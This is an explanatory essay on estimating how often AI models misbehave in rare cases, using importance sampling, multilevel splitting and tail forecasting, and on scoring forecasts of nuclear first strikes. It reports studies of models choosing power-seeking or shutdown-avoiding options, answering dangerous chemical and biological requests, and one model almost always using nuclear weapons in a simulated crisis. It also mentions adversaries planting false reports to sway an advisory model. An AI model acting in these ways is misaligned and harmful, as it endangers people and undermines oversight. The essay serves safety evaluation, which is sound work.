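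OpenAI has tried plain sampling on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later compared these rates with those found after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour with an estimated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

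The answers that recommend a strike also have to be identified, and there are so many answers that another model usually does this. If the grading model wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in a million, about 99% of the flags will be false, so people would have to read every flagged answer.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because the tester draws answers from a shifted version of the model, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the shift. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and q(y) the probability that the shifted model does. The tester draws N answers from the shifted model, and each strike recommendation counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1:

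estimate = (1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over all answers that recommend a strike.

Suppose the original model recommends a strike in 1 answer in 10,000, and the shifted model does so in half of its answers, with every such answer 5,000 times as likely as before. Out of 1,000 answers drawn from the shifted model, about 500 recommend a strike, and each counts as 1/5,000. These add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 draws gives the original model's correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the tester drew 1,000 answers from the original model instead, there would be about a 90% chance that none recommended a strike.

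The method can give badly wrong estimates if the shifted model reaches the event in only some of the ways that the original does. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat this as the central difficulty. Suppose that nine-tenths of the original model's strike recommendations follow a false report of incoming missiles, and the rest follow an argument about deterrence. The shifted model recommends a strike because of the deterrence argument in half its answers, but because of the false report only once in a million. Nearly every set of 1,000 draws will miss the false-report answers and give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. About one set in a thousand will include a false-report answer, which has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to 9%. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs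 the method once will almost certainly get the low estimate, and won't be able to detect the error from the 500 strike recommendations in the sample.

Long answers make this worse. The correction for an answer is the product of the corrections for each word, so a correction of 0.9 for each word gives a total correction of about 1/200 for a 50-word answer. The tester must also know the original model's probability for each answer, which an outsider who receives only text can't calculate.

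Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that, for a fixed prompt, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Plain sampling with that many samples would usually find nothing. A tester can shift the inputs instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for school mathematics problems, where a small set of inputs accounts for a disproportionate share of the failures.

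### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If a briefing has to pass three stages before the model recommends a strike, then

P(strike) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given 1) × P(stage 3, given 2) × P(strike, given 3).

A tester might start with 1,000 random briefings and score the model's advice on each by how forceful it is. The tester sets the first threshold so that the 100 highest-scoring briefings pass, then tries 900 small changes to those briefings. If the advice on a changed briefing still passes the threshold, the tester adds that briefing to the set. If not, the tester counts the old briefing again. The rules for making changes keep common kinds of briefing common, so the new set of 1,000 resembles a random sample of the briefings in the original collection that pass the threshold.

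The top tenth of the new set defines the second threshold, and the tester repeats the procedure until some of the advice is to strike. If that happens for 100 of the 1,000 briefings in the fourth set, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, from 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with 3,700 runs would have a 69% chance of finding no strike. At best, the standard error of the splitting estimate is about 19% of its value, and plain sampling would need roughly 280,000 runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because many briefings in the later sets are near-copies of one another.

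In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this design to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing time and are easy to score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting, 3,700 runs gave an estimated probability of 2.3 in 10,000 that an answer would reach 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models whose makers keep the internals private. In the four cases also checked by plain sampling, the two methods agreed. The researchers claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range of those checks.

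Rare event sampling depends on a score that shows which runs are getting closer to the event. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues looked for extreme heatwaves in a climate simulator. When they scored each run by its current temperature, the usual choice, the results levelled off at heatwaves expected about once in 100 years, as if nothing hotter were possible. When they instead used an AI forecast of the coming temperature, 400 runs gave accurate estimates for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years. Scoring a model's runs by how forceful its advice is could work as poorly as using current temperature. If the model went straight from advising patience to advising a strike, the tester would have no intermediate stages to use and might conclude that it never recommends a strike.

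### Forecasting large-scale use from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model gives the unwanted answer to each query, so the event doesn't need to occur in the test. Two briefings may both produce harmless advice in every test run, even though the chance of a strike recommendation is 1 in a million for one and 1 in 10,000 for the other. Some models provide word probabilities, from which a tester can calculate such small chances directly.

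They then look at how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they find that for large n, roughly,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. This form comes from extreme value theory, which flood engineers apply to each year's highest tide. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by the same factor. In an invented example that uses two measured points instead of ten, the factor is two-thirds:

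| Number of briefings | −log₁₀ Q | Chance of a strike recommendation on the worst briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test briefings once would almost certainly see no strike, even though the forecast for 100,000 briefings is alarming.

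Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

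Another experiment used multiple-choice questions in which one option had the model seek power or avoid being shut down, which is closer to choosing an action in a crisis. The queries were 100,000 different sets of instructions about the model's role. When no instructions in the test made the bad option more likely than not, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. None of the forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many queries as the test.

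The forecast assumes that the test contains the kinds of query that cause the worst behaviour. If 1 briefing in 5,000 reports a missile launch, a test of 1,000 briefings has an 82% chance of including none, while 50,000 uses would include about ten. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the other briefings. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found a similar failure with real user prompts marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

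Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models so that the forecast from a small test would match the results of a larger one. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But the larger test used in training has to contain the rare kind of input, so a developer must already have thought of it.

### Down to one in a billion

Two studies from 2026 estimated much smaller probabilities by choosing very simple events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a small model given random input would pick a particular token as its top choice for the next token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This avoids the difficulty of searching through text,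 but some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible input.

Even the correct answers in this test are uncertain. Earlier researchers estimated them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its estimated probability has a standard error of 48%.

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the chance that a particular token appears anywhere in a short text. For each text the original model wrote, they could add up the probability it gave that token at each position until the token appeared. The average of these sums is the true probability, which they could estimate to within about 1% even for tokens that almost never appear. They then tested importance sampling on these events, using 38,400 runs to train a shifted model. For events with probabilities between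 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 128 more runs typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing that plain sampling would need, including the training.

The advantage shrank when the event could happen in more ways. For texts that had to contain three given words in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient as plain sampling, and it was less efficient for the more common combinations. A strike recommendation can take far more forms than three words in any order. The largest model in either study had only about 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

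### How to score an estimator

Squared error is a poor way to compare such methods. Measured relative to the true rate, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has a squared error of 9,801, so a method that always gave zero could score best. Yang and colleagues instead measure error as the number of factors of ten between the estimate and the true rate, which makes the error of a zero estimate infinite. They report the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within.

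Parulekar and Liu use a family of scoring rules with an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low. One older member of this family, for true probability q and estimate p, is

loss = q/p − log(q/p) − 1, using natural logarithms.

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so a method's results cannot be averaged if any of its estimates is zero. Parulekar and Liu add a small constant inside the calculation to keep that loss finite, and their rules are still proper.

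Which method did better depended on the penalty for each kind of error. The splitting method was usually better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about the same. A rival method that tends to overestimate did better when the penalty for underestimates was much heavier. That heavier penalty seems right for a model that might advise on nuclear weapons, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A developer should choose the penalty before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick the one that favours their preferred method.

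### The rate depends on the inputs

All these methods estimate a rate for a particular set of inputs. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with a small language model, and using a different one could change the results enormously. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models gave extremely long answers to 55% of the prompts from one source and 0.9% of those from another. Both figures could be accurate, because each is a rate for a different set of prompts.

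Here is an invented model whose behaviour on each kind of briefing is known exactly:

| Kind of briefing | Chance of a strike recommendation | Share of test inputs | Share of inputs in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 20% |
| Tense, no sign of attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% | 60% |
| Apparent attack under way | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

With the test inputs, the model recommends a strike about once in 77,000 uses overall, or less than once in 50,000. With the crisis inputs, the same model recommends one in 1 of every 50 uses, or about 1,000 times in 50,000. Better sampling of the test inputs would only make the first estimate more precise. A real model's rate can change even more between sets of inputs. GPT-5.2 went from almost never using nuclear weapons in one crisis test to almost always using them in another.

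Reliability engineers call the mix of tasks that a system receives in use its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the chance that it completes the next n tasks drawn from that profile without a failure. For an ordinary chatbot, developers can estimate the profile from last month's conversations. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the test setup and the real service, and little from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

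That is encouraging for chatbots, but it comes from a few months of ordinary use. OpenAI warns that conversations after a world event may not resemble past ones, and a nuclear crisis would be an extreme example. An opponent might also plant false reports to influence the advice, and the inputs would then not be a random draw from any collection.

A developer can at least report the chance of a strike recommendation for each kind of briefing, as the invented table does, instead of a single average. Officials could then apply their own guess about how common each kind would be. A rate of 1 in 10 for apparent attacks would be a reason to reject the model however rare those briefings were. Reporting rates this way doesn't help with kinds of briefing that nobody thought to test.

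### The same methods inside a simulator

Importance sampling and splitting work on any program that someone can rerun, including a simulator of the crisis itself. A developer could use them to estimate that simulated governments launch a first strike in one of every million crises, without running many millions of crises. The estimate would be the probability of a first strike under the simulator's rules.

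Lancelin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for heatwaves. They checked their estimates from 400 runs against 50,000 ordinary runs of the same climate simulator, and say that their work doesn't address how well the simulator's rare events match real ones. Similarly, neither a more precise estimate nor more games can reveal a wrong rule in a nuclear simulator.

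## Whether a model's confidence can be scored

Suppose a warning model reports a 1% chance of a nuclear first strike in the next year. Sceptics argue that nobody can ever know whether to believe it:

1. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.
2. No first strike has ever happened.
3. So no record can show that a model's confidence about first strikes is calibrated.

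Calibration describes a set of forecasts, not a single one. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 different events and ten of them happen. If one of those events was a first strike, its true chance could have been 0.001% or 30%, and the total would have been much the same. A good overall record is therefore little evidence that the forecast for the first strike was accurate.

A year without a first strike is an outcome that can count against a prediction, even though no first strike has happened. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a tester can reject a predicted yearly chance p once the probability of n such years in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls below 5%.

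| Yearly chance | Quiet years needed to reject it | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 299 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99% |

The absence of an attack since 1945 refutes a forecast of 10% a year, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only about two. The chance of no attack over that period is 92% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, the lower one would now have a probability of about two-thirds. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take 331 years without an attack. A single attack next year would shift the odds tenfold towards 1%, leaving it ahead by nearly five to one.

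So the sceptics are partly right. Years without an attack can show that a forecast is much too high, and an attack could show that one is much too low. But nobody alive today will see a record long enough to show that a forecast of 0.1% is right and one of 1% is wrong.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

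They found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 days. A warning model that reports every two weeks seems to fit this case. However, somebody has to mark each test answer as right or wrong, and for a first strike those marks can only come from a simulator.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a spell without failures should lead an observer to expect. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run without failure for a time t₀ will last a further time t is

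t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run perfectly for a thousand hours has even odds of running perfectly for another thousand. For the nuclear record, the formula gives even odds of another 81 years without an attack and a 1 in 82 chance of an attack in the next year, which is almost the same as Laplace's rule gives.

Anyone who wants to claim much more than the testing supports has to get the confidence from somewhere else. In one example, an assessor wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand, so she more or less has to believe the claim before the test starts. A developer's good record isn't enough to justify that belief. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next one will.

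### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior beliefs are hard to state honestly. Laplace and Jeffreys each had to assign a weight to every possible failure rate. When the data contain no failures, those weights largely determine the estimated rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. She states only her confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then considers every set of weights compatible with that statement and uses the least favourable. After n trials without a failure, her confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit p (where p is above ε) is at least

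θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

A standard statistical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

The formula also works for quiet years. Suppose three analysts want to claim that the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is no more than 1%, and each starts with some confidence that it is really no more than 0.01%:

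| Confidence in 0.01% or less, before the record | Confidence in 1% or less, after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 20% |

The first analyst held most of her 95% confidence before she looked at the record. For a limit of 0.1% instead of 1%, the quiet years raise her confidence only from 90% to 91%. No number of quiet years can support a limit below 0.01%, because her starting statement didn't distinguish between rates in that range. The method shows how much of a conclusion came from the analyst, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of evidence.

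Evidence also loses value when the system changes. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a carmaker updates a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure that the new version is at least as safe, she needs about 170 million more miles to make the same claim about it. AI developers replace their models far more often than carmakers replace their cars. The record of years without nuclear war has a similar problem, because the number of nuclear powers has grown from one to nine.

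*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a later application of the method, in which the maker limits early deployment and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. A warning model introduced this way would produce evidence about its false alarms, but it could run for decades without producing any about missed attacks.

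### Questions that do have answers

Instead of waiting 299 years, a tester can ask the model 299 questions about the next few months, covering events such as missile tests, border clashes, expelled ambassadors or changes in alert level. If the model gives each event a 1% chance, the events are unrelated, and none happens, the tester can reject the 1% forecasts at the same 5% level. Questions about a single crisis wouldn't work, because their outcomes would tend to be the same.

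Developers can train models on such questions as well as test them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and rewarded it according to its Brier score. With the standard training method, the model became badly overconfident. It sometimes gave a probability of exactly zero to events that were merely unlikely. For example, one question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with the French president. The model's reasoning described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero", and its answer was 0.000. Overall, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

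Turtel and colleagues blame the way the standard training method compares answers. The model answers each question several times, and the method divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and the model answers 0% three times and 10% once. The 10% answer earns 0.01 less than the others if the event doesn't happen and 0.19 more if it does. Over many such questions, the two answers earn the same average reward. But after the division, the small loss and the large gain count equally, so the training pushes the model towards zero 19 times out of 20.

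Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. In a version trained on more questions, with penalties for gibberish, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and many forecasts that had been near zero rose.

Even without the faulty step, the Brier score barely penalizes a forecast of 0%. If an event's true chance is 1%, forecasting 0% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. The mistake matters far more in a warning system, because the system would dismiss every alarm.

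On 1,265 test questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.190, better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 but well behind the betting market's 0.151. It was also better calibrated than o1. To measure calibration, Turtel and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups of about 126. If every event in the lowest group had a true chance of 1%, there would be a 28% chance that none happened, so a model that forecast 0.1% for all of them could easily look as well calibrated as one that forecast 1%.

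Changing a model's prompt is easier than retraining it, but has done little to improve forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Telling a model to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, too little to rule out chance. Telling it to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030. That prompt also made the models more confident, moving the average forecast from 13 to 20 percentage points away from 50%.

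Training worked better in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), where it improved a small model's calibration and made its long-term predictions more consistent. Today's best models are much stronger than any of these and probably forecast better. Showing that their 1-in-1,000 forecasts are calibrated would still take thousands of resolved questions, none of which would be about a first strike.

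### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Most of these questions resolve within months, while the danger of a first strike may change over decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to slow, rare changes. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a region breaking away. The last questions resolved in 2022.

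Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the others on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else, so they weren't just raising more alarms. On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage.

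This is evidence that some people can forecast slow changes decades ahead, but it rests on just three countries that went nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that gave forecasters a fair chance. The specialists could also study countries that had already built the bomb, while a forecaster of first strikes has no earlier cases.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists' average was 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others' was 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but so would anyone who had given a lower number for any reason. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for the two periods together, as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

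One recommended score for catastrophes is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a strike a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the strike happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Fear of that penalty may keep forecasters from dismissing the danger. Until a strike happens, though, the logarithmic score, like the Brier score, favours whoever gives the lowest probability.

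Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody will ever know whether the true risk of a nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for those 25 years.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some errors show up without any outcome at all. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon next year and a 3% chance of a nuclear first strike. Every first strike is a use of nuclear weapons, so the second number can't be higher than the first. Changing both to 2.5% gives a better total Brier score whatever happens:

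| What happens | Total score for 2% and 3% | Total score for 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| Nuclear use, but no first strike | 0.96130 | 0.95125 |
| A first strike | 1.90130 | 1.90125 |

*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) lists other ways a model's probabilities can be inconsistent. A model may give two different probabilities for the same event, or its probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, such as each candidate winning an election, may add up to more than 100%. Soru and Marshall dealt with the first problem by setting the model's randomness to the minimum, after which repeated answers stayed within 1%. But rewording the question can still change the answer, as it did for models advising on a simulated crisis near Taiwan.

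Forecasts over different periods should fit together too. If the risk is constant and years are independent, a chance f over 10 years becomes 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰ over 100 years. The 1997 forecasts of nuclear use can be checked this way:

| Period | Specialists' average | Implied by their 10-year figure | Others' average | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
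| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

Unlike the others' figures, the specialists' fit together well. The mismatch in the others' figures isn't strictly a contradiction, since someone might expect the danger to fade. A group's average also grows more slowly than the formula predicts when its members disagree, even if each member is consistent.

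Proliferation specialists did well on both consistency and accuracy, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest that consistent forecasters are also more accurate. The support for this is thin, because expertise made no significant difference in their test of how closely people's forecasts for proliferation and borders followed the formula.

Consistent probabilities can still be far from correct. A model could divide its probability for every kind of attack by 100, raise its probabilities of "no attack" to match, and still pass the checks in this section. Consistency checks are useful for rejecting models, and they take little enough compute to run on thousands of pairs of questions.

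### Early indicators

A tester might also look for events that would happen well before a strike and make one more likely. Suppose a model estimates a 4% chance of a first strike in the next 20 years, and a 20% chance that a certain country will move its missiles to launch-on-warning by next December. Its 4% estimate would rise to 8% if the country does this and fall to 3% if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent, since 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 3% = 4%.

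By next December the tester can score the 20% estimate. She can also check whether the model's estimate moves to 8% or 3%, as predicted. But she can't check whether 8% and 3% are correct, because that would require many countries on launch-on-warning and some first strikes. The indicators in the KGB's RYAN catalogue had the same weakness.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that good short-term proxies for existential risks are hard to find. They propose to measure how informative a question is by asking forecasters to predict other forecasters' judgements of it. This helps a tester choose indicators that well-informed people would take seriously, but it doesn't show that those people are right.

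### Scoring forecasters against one another

The same idea can produce forecasts as well as questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. The organiser can pay the rewards straight away, even for a question about the next century.

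Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can go wrong if they all expect the others to be lazy. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years. Each can write down 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or work out 500 million with serious effort. If they win a prize only when all three agree, they can win with any of these numbers. Bob and Charlie no longer benefit from a lazy answer if they know that Anna always does the work and all three expect hard work to lead to the same number.

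To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases about three weeks ahead. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes, a second that they would be scored against a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and a third that they wouldn't be scored. On their main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, scoring against real outcomes worked slightly better.

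*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because people were predicting the forecasts of a proven panel rather than those of a group like their own. That gave them a stronger reason to be truthful. The superforecasters had also earned their reputation on ordinary questions like the ones asked. Nobody has a track record on nuclear first strikes, where the estimates of nuclear experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of about five. A forecaster scored this way would do best to repeat the view of whichever group they were asked to predict.

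Karger and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A forecaster with private information has a reason to leave it out of their forecast if the other group is unlikely to have it. They suggest large teams as a remedy, because if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers, so organisers should keep the teams anonymous. Neither precaution helps if the forecasters are copies of one language model, because the copies would match each other almost perfectly without communicating and would share every mistake.

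### When separate models agree

Using models from different companies ought to be better. Engineers have tried the equivalent with software, having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result. If each of three versions fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. They failed together far more often than independent versions would. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that failures are not independent in fairly unreliable programs, but can never show that they are independent in extremely reliable ones. For example, if joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran the system for a century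 would most likely see none.

Separately developed versions of a program can fail on the same inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two warning models each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both models would miss the same attack 1% of the time. Suppose instead that 90% of attacks are easy and each model misses 1% of those, while the other 10% are hard and each model misses 91% of those. Each model still misses 10% overall, but both miss 8.3% of all attacks, even if their misses are independent within each group.

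Language models also share much of their training text, so their errors are probably even more correlated. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and adding a hundred more models would barely help.

### Whether to state a number at all

Suppose officials have four models to choose from. Model A gives a first strike a higher probability than nuclear use in general, which is inconsistent, so they can reject it today. Model B is consistent, but 8% of the ordinary events it rated at 1% happened, so it is poorly calibrated on related cases. Models C and D pass both tests, but C puts the yearly chance of a first strike at 0.1% and D puts it at 1%. No available test can show that either is right.

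Some safety engineers would rather have no number than C's or D's. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that respected practitioners regard such probabilities as a waste of effort and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". These practitioners want better methods of assurance, without figures. The sceptics that Tetlock and colleagues describe similarly worry that forecasts of the unknowable offer false reassurance.

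The history of safety claims gives them some support. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that intensive and expensive analyses that find a system safe enough to use "are so often wrong", and that human wickedness isn't the reason. RYAN's 100-point scale is also a warning, because a precise figure made an untested assumption seem better supported than it was.

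Littlewood and Strigini answer that the doubt exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They argue that people who reject probabilities still rely on them when they claim that better methods make systems safer, because that is a claim about how often the systems will fail. Littlewood and Strigini also see a benefit in a calculation that shows little ground for confidence in a system before it goes into use, since the authorities can then refuse to use it or openly accept a higher risk as a political decision. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that with so many lives at stake, even a small improvement in forecasts one to five years ahead would be very valuable.

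The objection applies most strongly to a single precise figure. But leaving out numbers altogether invites misunderstanding, since an adviser could say "unlikely" to mean 10% and the president could take it to mean 0.1%. Officials with models C and D could report a yearly chance between 0.1% and 1%, and say that no test can narrow this range and that the true chance may lie outside it.

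## Setting the threshold for an alarm or a recommendation

Officials who know only that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 1% can still decide what to do if the whole range is on one side of the threshold for the action they are considering. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to act unnecessarily and how bad it would be to fail to act when needed.

### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

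Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, F the harm from acting on a false alarm, and M the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. On average, acting costs (1 − p)F and waiting costs pM, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M).

Ordering bomber crews to start their engines does little harm if the alarm is false and could save the bombers if it is real. If the harm from missing a real attack (M) is 10,000 times the harm from acting on a false alarm (F), the order is worthwhile at any probability of attack above about 0.01%. F is much larger for a missile launch, because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

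M is also smaller for a launch than it first appears. The incoming warheads will land whether or not the country fires back early, so M covers only what it loses by firing later. Montoya and Kemp, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, assuming that every Russian warhead worked. About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 the largest. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines. The more weapons survive, the less a country loses by waiting, and the higher the threshold for launching on a warning. In this invented example, F is 100:

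| If the country waits and the attack is real | M | Launch only above |
|---|---|---|
| It loses nearly all its weapons | 100 | 50% |
| It keeps some | 10 | 91% |
| It keeps plenty | 1 | 99% |
| Waiting costs it nothing | 0 | Never on a warning alone |

Montoya and Kemp favour waiting for confirmed detonations before retaliating. They argue that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option to launch on warning adds launches only when the warning is false. In its 2022 nuclear review, the government kept the option but said the country "does not rely on" it. A reply, War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, argues that Montoya and Kemp misjudge the effect on deterrence. The formula can't settle that dispute because it treats the probability of attack as fixed, while deterrence is meant to lower it.

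Officials can set their thresholds before a crisis. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) describes this approach for decisions in general. A high threshold can miss many real cases. In the paper's data analysis example, requiring decisive evidence kept false alarms rare but caught fewer than 40% of the real cases.

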